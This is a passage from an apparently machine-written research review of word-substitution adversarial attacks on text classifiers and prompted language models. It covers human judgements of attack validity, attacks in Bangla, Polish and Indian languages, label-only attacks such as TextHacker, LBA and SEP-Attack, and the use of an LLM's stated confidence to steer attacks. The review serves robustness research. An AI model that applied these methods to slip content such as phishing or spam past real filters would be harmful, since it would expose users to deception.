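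**Sentence similarity.** To test USE, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item with substitutes of a single type and measured the result's similarity to the original. Synonyms for the right sense, synonyms for the wrong sense and antonyms all lowered the similarity by about the same amount. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, far above BERT-Attack's minimum of 0.2. A larger, newer encoder behaved much the same way. Two models fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity were better at detecting antonyms, but at least one still couldn't tell the right sense from the wrong one. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

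Garg and Ramakrishnan had already found that when BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, its texts scored higher on USE, but people rated them lower.

Hauser and colleagues did find that replacements with higher word and sentence similarity were more likely to be valid. The two results are compatible because their sample mixed TextFooler's replacements with many unrelated words from the BERT-based attacks. Similarity helps detect unrelated words but is much less useful for choosing among related ones.

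Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, the grammar checker that TFAdjusted uses, found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form, and LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. It reported no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

### Texts that keep their label but not their meaning

An altered text can lose some of its meaning and still deserve its original label, and the definition of an adversarial example requires only that the label remain correct. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured this with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts from three sentiment datasets, including texts altered by nine attacks. Each participant labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals.

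| Texts | Correctly labelled by participants |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

For TextFooler, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. So although Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserve the meaning throughout, most of its altered reviews are still adversarial examples. The results for BAE's texts were little better than chance. In many of them, the attack had probably changed the sentiment itself, which would make the classifier's new answer correct.

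A replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing the correct label for the whole text. In a film review from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in the phrase "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". People who read the whole altered review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. The classifier gave too much weight to the one word and changed its prediction to positive.

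There is less human evidence on topic classification. In Ren and colleagues' test on AG's News, workers agreed with the official label for 63.9% of the originals and 58.0% of the texts altered by PWWS. The drop is small, but people had trouble reproducing the labels even for the original texts.

The validity checks published in 2026 mostly rely on models, and their results depend on what they compare. Cen and colleagues' check of fact-checking attacks was too lenient when it judged a whole rewrite, and agreed with people more often when it examined one fact at a time. Hauser and colleagues explain the favourable early ratings by people in a similar way. *LBA* uses GPT-4o to label the altered texts. Replacing "blood" with "lineage" could easily pass that test, since the item would still be world news. The entailment check in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent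 Adversarial Attacks* rejected most texts that had passed a cosine threshold of 0.95, so high sentence similarity is still a poor guarantee that meaning is preserved. The rejection rates from the fact-checking and hallucination studies don't carry over to TextFooler, because both studies used other attacks.

### Adversarial examples written by people

If the bad replacements come from bad lists, people choosing their own words should do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 paid workers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers could see which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its prediction. A separate group rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results. The table compares the workers with TextFooler on the same 170 reviews.

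| | People | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48.8% | 99.4% |
| Successful texts that kept their sentiment | 58% | 93% |
| Average loss of naturalness (five-point scale) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Texts with more grammatical errors than the original | 34.7% | 56.5% |
| Average queries per successful text | 10.9 | 515 |

(The naturalness and query figures cover only the successful texts that kept their sentiment.)

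People fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment in roughly 28% of the reviews (0.488 × 0.58). This is good evidence that valid adversarial examples exist and that finding them doesn't take thousands of queries. The rate is still lower than one might expect from people with a good command of English, and many of them seem to have let the sentiment change in order to change the prediction. The difference in naturalness between people and TextFooler was not statistically significant, and language researchers succeeded less often than the paid workers at the same task.

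In the review of the dull film, one worker changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest". Readers still found the review very negative, but the classifier labeled it positive. "Simplest" is not a synonym of "dullest", though it's a better replacement than "neatest".

The words people chose also suggest that very strict thresholds exclude good replacements. In the examples that kept their sentiment, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* reports an average cosine distance of 0.52 between the original word and the successful human replacement. That is a similarity of 0.48, while TFAdjusted requires at least 0.9. The paper may have used different word vectors from the attacks, since it reports an average distance of 0.58 for TextFooler's own replacements, more than TextFooler's settings should allow. Still, few of the human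 replacements could have come near TFAdjusted's threshold.

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) test classifiers with replacements that are much harder to dispute. They first change a few words of a test sentence. The new sentence must read naturally, but its meaning can differ from the original. They then check whether swapping one word of the new sentence for a synonym changes the prediction. In their main example, a classifier makes the same prediction for "a deep and meaningful film" and "a deep and meaningful movie", but its prediction changes when "film" becomes "movie" in a similar sentence that calls the film "moving".

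The method found a close variant that the classifier got wrong for 96.0–99.8% of the test sentences, even when the classifier had been trained to resist word substitution. For classifiers with that training, it changed only 1.3 words on average. Not every swap was as harmless as "film" and "movie", and one changed a "bad" school production to an "unhealthy" one. The results show that a classifier can pass a test on a fixed set of sentences and fail on close variants of them, but they don't measure how often it would make such mistakes on ordinary text, because the method deliberately searches for weak points.

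### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Researchers disagree about what makes a change of wording imperceptible. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes attacks meant to preserve a text's appearance, for instance through small spelling changes, from those meant to preserve its meaning. Word-substitution attacks are of the second kind, so a visible change doesn't count as a failure if the meaning stays the same. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) is stricter. It accepts easily noticed changes only if the purpose is to make a classifier more robust, because a person or a grammar checker would catch them in a real system.

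Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech and phishing messages must get past a filter and then have their intended effect on readers. They conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people read the output, because their participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. But the participants knew that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, and they were asked to judge which ones. Someone reading email has no such warning and no original to compare it with. Clumsy wording may make that reader suspicious, but many genuine messages are also clumsily worded.

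Some attackers can ignore human readers, such as a spammer who wants an advert in a language model's training data. Others need particular words to stay unchanged. A phishing message can still work with an odd adjective but not with the wrong bank name, and a false story about a manned rocket no longer makes the intended claim if the rocket becomes a "desolate bomb". An attacker could protect such words by excluding them from substitution.

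Low average quality also matters less to an attacker than to a researcher. If only 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve the meaning, its success rate greatly exaggerates how often a classifier fails on texts that keep their original meaning. But a spammer with 25 different messages altered to fool the classifier could still expect about one to keep its meaning, and could find it by reading them.

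## Attacks in languages other than English

TextFooler's counter-fitted embeddings, stop-word list and sentence encoder are all English. To attack a classifier in Bangla or Polish, a researcher has to replace them, often with lower-quality ones. A low success rate in such a language may mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the attack had few good substitutes to try.

### Replacing the English resources

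Some languages have synonym dictionaries modelled on WordNet, such as IndoWordNet for the languages of India and Słowosieć for Polish, but their coverage is uneven. Ordinary word vectors, which Lepekhin and Sharoff used for English and Russian, exist for many more languages. An attack can also use a masked language model, either a multilingual BERT or one trained on the target language, to predict words that fit a masked position.

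The sentence encoder is easier to replace. LaBSE, for example, maps sentences from many languages into the same vector space. *destroR*, the Bangla benchmark, uses it to check meaning and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paper describes LaBSE as much better than earlier encoders outside English, but adds that its similarity scores can be too high for very short Bangla texts.

Researchers tend to drop the remaining checks. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, adapted BAE to several languages using multilingual versions of BERT and USE. They removed its part-of-speech check and its ban on replacing stop words because both depend on the language. Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, also let their attacks change stop words,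 partly because they found no reliable stop-word lists for the Indian languages they studied. Without these checks, an attack can make substitutions that its English original would reject.

### Agreement

Dictionaries list synonyms in their base form, which is often the wrong form for the sentence. Polish adjectives, for example, change with the gender, number and case of the noun. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, give the masculine pair "sympatyczny" and "miły", roughly "nice" and "pleasant". In a review that praises a "sympatyczna kelnerka" (a nice waitress), the replacement has to be the feminine "miła", because "miły kelnerka" is ungrammatical.

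Replacing a noun is harder, because other words agree with it. The Polish sentence "Książka była ciekawa" means "The book was interesting". If an attack replaces the feminine "książka" with the masculine "tom" ("volume"), the verb and adjective must also change, giving "Tom był ciekawy". An attack that swaps one word at a time would produce "Tom była ciekawa", in which neither the verb nor the adjective agrees with the noun.

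To avoid such errors, an attack needs one program that reduces each word to its dictionary form and another that puts the replacement into the form the sentence requires. Słowosieć helps with adjectives, since it also covers their feminine forms. Chrabąszcz and colleagues show a successful attack in which "niniejszy regulamin" ("these terms") became "następujący regulamin" ("the following terms"), where the adjective still agrees with the noun. Word vectors also help, because each inflected form has its own vector, so the candidates are already inflected, though not always in the form the sentence needs.

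For many languages the necessary programs don't exist or aren't good enough. Ghosh and colleagues designed an attack that would replace words with other inflected forms, but they lacked the resources to test it on Indian languages.

### How many synonyms the attack can try

The number of available synonyms strongly affects the results. Ghosh and colleagues ran one synonym attack in 12 languages against IndicBERTv2, a model pretrained on Indian languages and fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The attack ranks words by TextFooler's formula but masks each word instead of deleting it, and it takes candidate replacement words from IndoWordNet.

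They also tested an attack that replaces a single letter with one that sounds similar, such as a short vowel with the corresponding long one. This attack needs no dictionary and had between 2.7 and 4.2 candidates per word in every language, while the synonym attack had between 1.1 and 10.8. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Language | Synonyms per word | Accuracy before and after synonym attack | Success, synonyms | Success, similar-sounding letters |
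|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 10.8 | 95.5% → 16.0% | 83% | 70% |
| Gujarati | 6.0 | 94.1% → 26.9% | 71% | 72% |
| Odia | 3.9 | 93.0% → 26.5% | 72% | 72% |
| Punjabi | 3.9 | 94.9% → 31.8% | 66% | 72% |
| Assamese | 3.4 | 92.9% → 41.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Kannada | 3.2 | 93.7% → 62.4% | 33% | 66% |
| Bodo | 3.0 | 85.6% → 26.2% | 69% | 84% |
| Marathi | 2.5 | 94.6% → 56.9% | 40% | 66% |
| Bengali | 2.1 | 95.4% → 51.3% | 46% | 73% |
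| Malayalam | 1.9 | 93.9% → 77.1% | 18% | 63% |
| Telugu | 1.6 | 94.7% → 67.3% | 29% | 71% |
| Tamil | 1.1 | 94.8% → 79.1% | 17% | 65% |

The attack succeeded more often when it had more synonyms to choose from (rank correlation 0.90). The synonym attack alone makes the model look extremely fragile in Hindi and robust in Tamil. An attack that substitutes similar-sounding letters shrinks the gap between the two languages from more than 60 points to about 5.

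Entailment shows the same contrast. Before the attack, IndicBERTv2 was right on 71.8% of the Hindi pairs and 71.7% of the Tamil pairs. When the attack changed the hypothesis, accuracy fell to 7.5% in Hindi and 57.5% in Tamil, a difference that starting accuracy can't explain. The attack had 12.7 synonyms per word to choose from in Hindi and 0.8 in Tamil.

Ghosh and colleagues observe that classifiers were most robust to both kinds of attack in the Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), and suggest that letter changes were less effective partly because these languages have complex morphology. Morphology may also explain the shortage of synonyms. These languages build long words by adding suffixes, and a word with several suffixes won't match a dictionary entry unless the attack first removes them. If so, a Tamil attack that handled suffixes would find many more candidates,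 and some of the apparent robustness would disappear.

The paper has no human ratings of the synonyms, so Hindi's long lists may also contain more words in the wrong sense. To test the letter attack in Hindi and Bengali, three native speakers of each language listened to recordings of 50 texts. They identified the correct sentiment of 94% of the original Hindi texts and 90% of the altered ones, compared with 91% and 82% in Bengali. Most of the altered texts therefore kept their correct label, so it is reasonable to compare the synonym attack with the letter attack.

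### Candidates from language models

A language model can propose words in languages that have no synonym dictionary, but the quality of its proposals depends on its proficiency in the language. Roth and colleagues tested this with a single classifier, a small multilingual version of BERT fine-tuned on product reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and separately on tweets in those languages and Arabic. They attacked it with their adapted BAE and with CLARE, which can also insert and merge words, and set limits of between 16 and 4,096 queries per text. An attack counted as successful only if the altered text met minimum scores for similarity, fluency and still being in the original language.

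The attacks were about equally successful in most of the languages, less successful in German and least successful in Arabic. Roth and colleagues attribute the German result partly to shorter test texts, in which one bad replacement lowers the fluency score more. For Arabic, they mention that the language is richly inflected, that multilingual BERT was trained on less Arabic, and that it splits Arabic words poorly. The last two reasons concern the attack as much as the classifier, because the attack takes its candidate words from multilingual BERT. If those candidates are poor, fewer altered texts will pass the checks, even if the classifier is fragile.

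The checks also let through very bad replacements. A French reviewer wrote that a new battery did "à peine" ("barely") better than the old one. The adapted BAE changed "à peine" to "vraiment bon" ("really good"), which is ungrammatical and turns the criticism into praise, but the similarity score was 0.99. CLARE replaced the review's last word, "Décevant" ("Disappointing"), with "Ravel", and the language detector still classified the text as French with 97% confidence.

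In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested a word-substitution attack on two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.2-3B. They used the English, Spanish, Greek, French, Bulgarian and Thai versions of XNLI, an entailment dataset that has the same sentence pairs in 15 languages. The attack replaced each token with a probability of 15%, taking candidates from a separate BERT model for each language. It didn't rank the words or query the target, so it was much closer to random noise than to TextFooler.

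Before the attack, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 73% in English and Spanish to 56% in Thai. Afterwards, accuracy in all six languages was within 4 points, and in most of them Gemini answered "neutral" far too often. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as Gemini choosing a safe answer when uncertain. But "neutral" may have become the correct answer for some pairs, such as those where "kid" was changed to "girl". Nobody checked the altered pairs, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy was due to Gemini's errors.

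An attacker can also mix languages within a sentence. *SenTest* (2023) cites an attack of this kind, using both single words and phrases, that lowered XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI from 79.85% to 8.18%. Many of the altered sentences would make sense only to someone who knows all the languages in them, and the result provides little evidence of how XLM-R would handle synonyms within any one language.

### Accuracy before the attack

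Comparing points of accuracy lost can make a model look most fragile in the language in which it is most accurate. Gemini's accuracy was 17 points higher in English than in Thai before the pairs were altered, and the two scores were within 4 points of each other afterward, so it must have lost at least 13 points more in English. That doesn't make it less robust in English, since its answers across 25 runs on the altered pairs were most consistent in English and least consistent in Thai.

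Llama's results in Thai are an extreme case. Ioannou and colleagues were surprised that its accuracy fell less in Thai than in Spanish or French. But Llama answered "entailment" for almost every Thai pair, so it was right on only 34% of them before the attack. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%, so the attack could remove almost no accuracy above chance.

The attack success rate avoids part of this problem by leaving out texts the model misclassified before the attack. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT for entailment and attacked it by replacing letters in the hypothesis with random letters of the same type. Its original accuracy was 46.3% in Assamese and 62.9% in Hindi, but the implied success rates were much closer, at 88% in Assamese and 92% in Hindi. The texts that the model classified correctly were therefore no easier to attack in Assamese than in Hindi.

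### Models built for a particular language

One might expect a model pretrained mainly on one language to resist attacks in that language better than a multilingual model does. The Bangla benchmark found the opposite. *destroR* tested five models on four collections of Bangla posts and comments, sorted into positive, negative and neutral. It ran TextFooler and BAE alongside three attacks of its own, which paraphrase the text, translate it into English and back, or replace words with suggestions from XLM-R. These are the average success rates for the two established attacks:

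| Model | Main pretraining languages | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | Bangla | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| BanglishBERT | Bangla, including text mixed with English | 39.6% | 64.2% |
| IndicBERTv2 | Indian languages | 33.0% | 57.7% |
| XLM-R | 100 languages | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| MuRIL | Indian languages | 20.6% | 40.2% |

These rates would probably be higher without a defence, because the benchmark in *destroR* tested every model only after training it on altered texts. The paper's own word-swap attack succeeded on 26–31% of texts in an earlier test against an unprotected BanglaBERT classifier, but on none in the benchmark. The paper also relies on a single run, uses no human judges, and doesn't name a Bangla source for TextFooler's synonyms.

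Some of the successful attacks are questionable too. In one example, the word-swap attack replaced the word for "we" with the word for "one person" in a sentence about harmless Bengalis, and the classifier then labeled the sentence positive instead of neutral. The swap hardly changed the sentiment, but it changed who the sentence was about.

*destroR* treats MuRIL's robustness as a property of the model and attributes it to a broader vocabulary of word fragments. Ghosh and colleagues' sentiment results don't support this as a general rule. Averaged over their languages, substituting similar-sounding letters fooled MuRIL about 78% of the time, and XLM-R and IndicBERTv2 about 71%. XLM-R was less accurate before the attack, though, and the attack needed to change only 10% of the words to fool it, compared with 18% for IndicBERTv2.

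The Polish study compared large language models that had no training on the tasks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues fine-tuned a small Polish RoBERTa classifier as a proxy. They ranked the words of each text with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and replaced the highest-ranked ones with related words from Słowosieć. They then gave the altered texts to Bielik, a Polish model, and to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy before the attack and the second is the attack's success rate, averaged over different numbers of changed words.

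| Task | Bielik | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses, abusive or not | 54%, 18.2% | 54%, 2.2% | 45%, 23.9% |
| Shop reviews, five ratings | 50%, 14.5% | 49%, 10.3% | 47%, 22.1% |
| Cyberbullying | 65%, 17.3% | 82%, 5.6% | 87%, 6.2% |
| Reviews of hotels and medical care | 40%, 24.2% | 68%, 1.6% | 69%, 1.3% |
| Reviews of products and universities | 33%, 30.7% | 66%, 3.4% | 67%, 7.0% |

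Bielik was the easiest to fool on three of the five tasks, despite its focus on Polish. It was also much less accurate than the other models on those tasks before the attack, which may explain the difference. On the contract clauses, all three models were about as accurate as random guessing, so the attack's success rates there are a poor measure of robustness.

The rates are far below TextFooler's usual results, but the attack was much weaker. It replaced words without checking how the target responded and couldn't try a second synonym if the first failed. Słowosieć also supplies broader terms and names of parts, which may not preserve the meaning. Simulated typing errors in the same words fooled every model more often than the related words did, on every task. On cyberbullying, for example, typing errors fooled Bielik 45.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for related words.

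### What the comparisons hold equal

The Bangla and Polish studies each cover one language, so neither can show whether a multilingual model is weaker there than elsewhere. The comparisons that cover several languages control for different things:

| Comparison | Same in every language | Differs between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in 12 Indian languages (Ghosh and colleagues) | Model, task and search method | Number and quality of synonyms |
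| Similar-sounding letters in the same 12 (Ghosh and colleagues) | Model, task, search method and, roughly, the number of candidates | Word length and script |
| BAE and CLARE in up to five languages (Roth and colleagues) | Classifier, query limits and thresholds | Text length and the quality of the proposed words |
| Random replacement in six languages (Ioannou and colleagues) | Target model, sentence pairs and chance of replacing each token | Accuracy before the attack and the BERT model that proposes words |

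None of these comparisons controls for synonym quality, which would require native speakers to rate replacements in each language. The comparison using similar-sounding letters is the closest to a fair test of the model. Its success rates ranged from 63% to 84%, compared with 17% to 83% for synonyms, so most of the differences in the synonym results probably come from the availability of replacement words.

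Some differences between languages seem to remain even when words have similar numbers of synonyms. Assamese, Kannada and Bodo each had slightly more than three synonyms per word, but the synonym attack succeeded 55% of the time in Assamese, 33% in Kannada and 69% in Bodo. Bodo was also the most vulnerable to the letter attack, and Kannada the least. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weakness in Bodo to its small share of the training text. Kannada words are longer, so changing one letter leaves more of the word intact, but that can't explain why the synonym attack also succeeded less often.

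## Label-only classifiers and large language models

Many deployed classifiers return only a label, without the scores that TextFooler uses to rank words and compare candidates. Most single replacements leave the label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which ones bring the text closer to being misclassified.

### Working back from a misclassified text

Most label-only attacks first replace words at random until the label changes, which usually leaves a badly damaged text. They then repair the text by restoring original words or trying closer synonyms for as long as the label stays wrong. Each query provides more information at this stage because the text is near the point where the label changes, so restoring an important word often brings back the correct label.

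*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses these reversals to learn which words matter. The attack keeps a weight, initially zero, for every word of the text and each of its candidate replacements. If a misclassified review contains "picture" and the attack tries "movie" in its place, both words have a weight.

- If the label stays wrong, "movie" gains 0.5 and "picture" loses 1. The total for that position falls, since the choice of word there made no difference.
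- If the correct label returns, "movie" loses 0.5 and "picture" gains 1. The total rises, and the attack becomes less likely to touch that position again.

Yu and colleagues tested TextHacker on 1,000 texts from each dataset. They allowed four candidates per word, 2,000 queries per text and changes to at most 25% of the words. These are the results against BERT (Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers sorted by topic):

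| Dataset | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 63.2% | 11.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| MR | 73.1% | 11.4% |
| IMDB | 81.5% | 3.4% |
| Yelp | 63.2% | 6.7% |

A particle swarm attack with access to the classifier's scores did slightly better on MR, at 74.4%, but much worse on AG's News, at 45.8%. Particle swarm search needs more than 2,000 queries on longer texts, so the AG's News result doesn't show that scores are useless.

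The learned weights serve much the same purpose as TextFooler's ranking. Without them, the search still succeeded on 79.6% of the IMDB reviews, but it changed 6.2% of the words instead of 3.4%.

TextHacker also fooled Amazon's commercial sentiment service on 15 of 20 IMDB reviews, compared with 13 for each of two rival attacks. The sample is small, but the test shows that an attacker can fool a commercial service without seeing its scores.

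### Smaller query budgets

*LBA* (July 2026) makes do with 50 queries for a sentence from MR and 400 for an IMDB review. It starts from the same kind of random rewriting, then repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words. Before spending a query, it compares the proposal x′ with the current text x and accepts it with a probability that depends on

α = min(1, [π(x′) g(x | x′)] / [π(x) g(x′ | x)]).

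Here g favours small changes in meaning, and π is the product of two estimates, which are how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far and how good the text is. Text quality is a weighted sum of a low share of changed words (0.50), USE similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). The attack can compute all of this without querying the classifier, so it discards many poor proposals before testing them. The procedure is Metropolis–Hastings sampling.

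The tests used 500 texts from each dataset. The table covers the smallest budgets, with BERT as the target. Among the label-only rivals, TextHoaxer changed the fewest words.

| Dataset | Queries | Success, label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, TextHoaxer | Success, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
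| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share the same random start. An attack succeeds once this start changes the label, and the remaining queries only improve the text. The paper states no cap on the number of changed words. These success rates therefore measure how easily heavy rewriting fools BERT, and LBA's own contribution is to change a smaller share of the words. TextFooler often runs out of queries.

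Such a cap matters a great deal. Three papers from 2026 ran the label-only attack LeapAttack against BERT on MR with 100 queries:

| Paper | LeapAttack's success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| *PivotAttack* | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| *SEP-Attack* | 63.1% | not given |
| *LBA* | 93.6% | 17.0% |

The last two papers also report similar results for TextFooler on MR with 100 queries, at 47.1% and 51.9%. Their BERT classifiers were probably about equally easy to fool, so most of the gap for LeapAttack must come from differences in how much rewriting was accepted.

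Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets. They gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR sentences. Ordinary disagreement will explain some of the remaining 30%, but Jin and colleagues' judges agreed on 92% of the MR sentences that TextFooler had altered.

*PivotAttack* (March 2026) avoids the random start. It looks for a small set S of words that hold the prediction in place, by estimating

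p(S) = P[f(z) = f(x)],

where x is the original text, f(x) its label, and z a copy of x that keeps the words in S and has others masked at random. In a phrase about "one great character interaction", keeping "great" was not enough to secure the positive label, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces those words with synonyms. With 100 queries it fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR sentences, 39.7% of Yahoo! questions and 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Against an LSTM, choosing the set at random lowered the success rate only from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

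### Texts prepared on substitute models

An attacker can also do nearly all the work on other classifiers. Jin and colleagues found that film reviews altered to fool one classifier seldom fooled another, but TextFooler stops as soon as the first classifier's prediction changes, which may leave the text only just misclassified. *SEP-Attack* (May 2026) keeps going. To attack BERT, it uses four substitutes: an LSTM, a convolutional network, RoBERTa and a relative of BERT called ALBERT. It measures how firmly they favour the correct label y by

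δ(X) = Σ_n w_n [M_n(X, y) − max_{y′≠y} M_n(X, y′)],

where M_n is the score from substitute n and w_n its weight. The attack works as follows.

1. It chooses four sets of weights that differ from one another, since the attacker doesn't know which substitutes most resemble the target.
2. For each set, it ranks the words by deletion and replaces them with the synonyms that lower δ most, until it has changed 20% of the text.
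3. It restores the least useful changes until no more than 15% of the text differs from the original.
4. It repeats the last two steps ten times, then picks the ten versions for which δ stays low after small further changes.

Only these ten go to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them fools it. The paper used 500 texts from each dataset. The middle column of the table shows an earlier method that runs TextFooler on a group of substitutes.

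| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 tries | TextFooler on substitutes, 10 tries | TextFooler on BERT, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 19.1% | 47.1% |
| AG's News | 58.8% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 27.5% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 37.4% | 7.1% |

The last column is a poor guide for long texts. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler would use up its 100 queries before it finished ranking them. The middle column is a better comparison, and there altered texts seem to transfer well if the attacker pushes them far enough past the boundary. This can mean changing many words. The 15% cap allows 32 changes in an average IMDB review and doesn't limit their effect on the meaning. The final selection of ten versions added little. Without it, the success rate was 58.4% on AG's News and 92.7% on Yelp.

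The attack also worked on commercial sentiment services. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba's service and 75.3% against Google's. The best rival attacks, with 100 queries each, succeeded 59.8% and 37.1% of the time, respectively.

### Asking a model for its confidence

A large language model that replies with a label will usually also give a confidence if prompted for one. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) used these stated confidences in place of the missing scores. They used one prompt to get up to 20 guesses at the label and another to get a rating of each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest". The attack gives higher-rated guesses more weight and uses each label's share of the total weight as its score.

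It then chooses up to five words at random and replaces each with a neighbour from the counter-fitted embeddings if that lowers the score of the current label. For one film review, Llama 3 8B gave the wrong label, negative, a score of 0.13. The score rose to 0.33 when "refreshingly serious" became "blithely serious", and to 0.78 when "look" became "heed". An attacker who saw only labels would have learned nothing from the first replacement, which left the label unchanged. The result may not be a fair adversarial example, because "refreshingly" was the main word of praise.

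The table gives success rates for 500 texts per dataset. SST-2 contains phrases and sentences from film reviews, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The three competing attacks use only labels.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Best rival | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, words ranked by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 90.6% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
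| Llama 3 8B, AG's News | 61.6% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 29.7% | 45.7% | 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 87.9% | 16.1% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B, AG's News | 66.0% | 26.4% | 38.3% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 31.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |

TextFooler's deletion-based word ranking still works when the only scores available are self-reported by the model, but it needs more queries (68 instead of 42 per successful attack for Llama on AG's News).

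The accuracies on AG's News are suspiciously low. In *SEP-Attack*, Llama 3 8B classified 81.6% of AG's News items correctly, 20 points more than here. Asking a model for 20 guesses is probably a poor way to get one good label, so the attack may have been tested on a weaker classifier than an ordinary prompt would produce.

The rates are far below the 80–93% that TextFooler achieved against BERT, but the constraints were tighter. Every successful text had an angular USE similarity of at least 0.84, or a cosine of about 0.88. When Hauser and colleagues required a similarity of 0.88 between TextFooler's output and the original text, its success rate against BERT on AG's News was 25.0%. By that standard, Llama and Mistral were no more robust than BERT, even though their attacker had no access to real scores.

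### Tests on prompted language models

The table lists the tests of large language models on topic and sentiment classification. Unless marked otherwise, topic results are for AG's News and sentiment results are for Yelp.

| Test | Model | Topic | Sentiment | Limits on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formento and colleagues, February 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 30.7% | 19.7% (SST-2) | 5 words, similarity threshold |
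| | Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 17.9% (SST-2) | the same |
| | GPT-4o | 9.2% | 14.6% (SST-2) | the same, with more candidates |
| *PivotAttack*, March 2026 | Gemma 3 | 88.7% (Yahoo!) | 39.8% | 100 queries, cap on changed words |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.5% (Yahoo!) | 16.1% | the same |
| *SEP-Attack*, May 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 65.0% | 10 tries, 15% of words |
| | Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 72.9% | the same |
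| | GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% | the same |
| *LBA*, July 2026 | Llama 2 7B | – | 63% | 200 queries, no stated cap |
| | Vicuna 7B | – | 75% | the same |
| | GPT-4o | – | 51% | the same |

The attacks had different constraints, so models in different groups can't be compared directly. For example, GPT-4o's sentiment results differ by a factor of more than three, but they come from attacks on different texts with very different limits. It is also unclear which model *LBA* tested, because the identifier it gives for GPT-4o includes "mini-tts", the name of a text-to-speech model.

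These models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and no one seems to have published a test of word-substitution attacks on the newest GPT, Claude or Gemini models used as topic or sentiment classifiers.

### BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about some models. They report that TextFooler fooled BERT 93.75% of the time, while RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow written instructions, resisted every attack. The evidence is too thin to support this:

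| Model and attack | Texts | Accuracy before | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TextFooler | 100 | 48% | 45 of 48 |
| RoBERTa, BERT-Attack | 20 | 35% | 0 of 7 |
| Flan-T5, TextFooler | not given | 35% | 0 |

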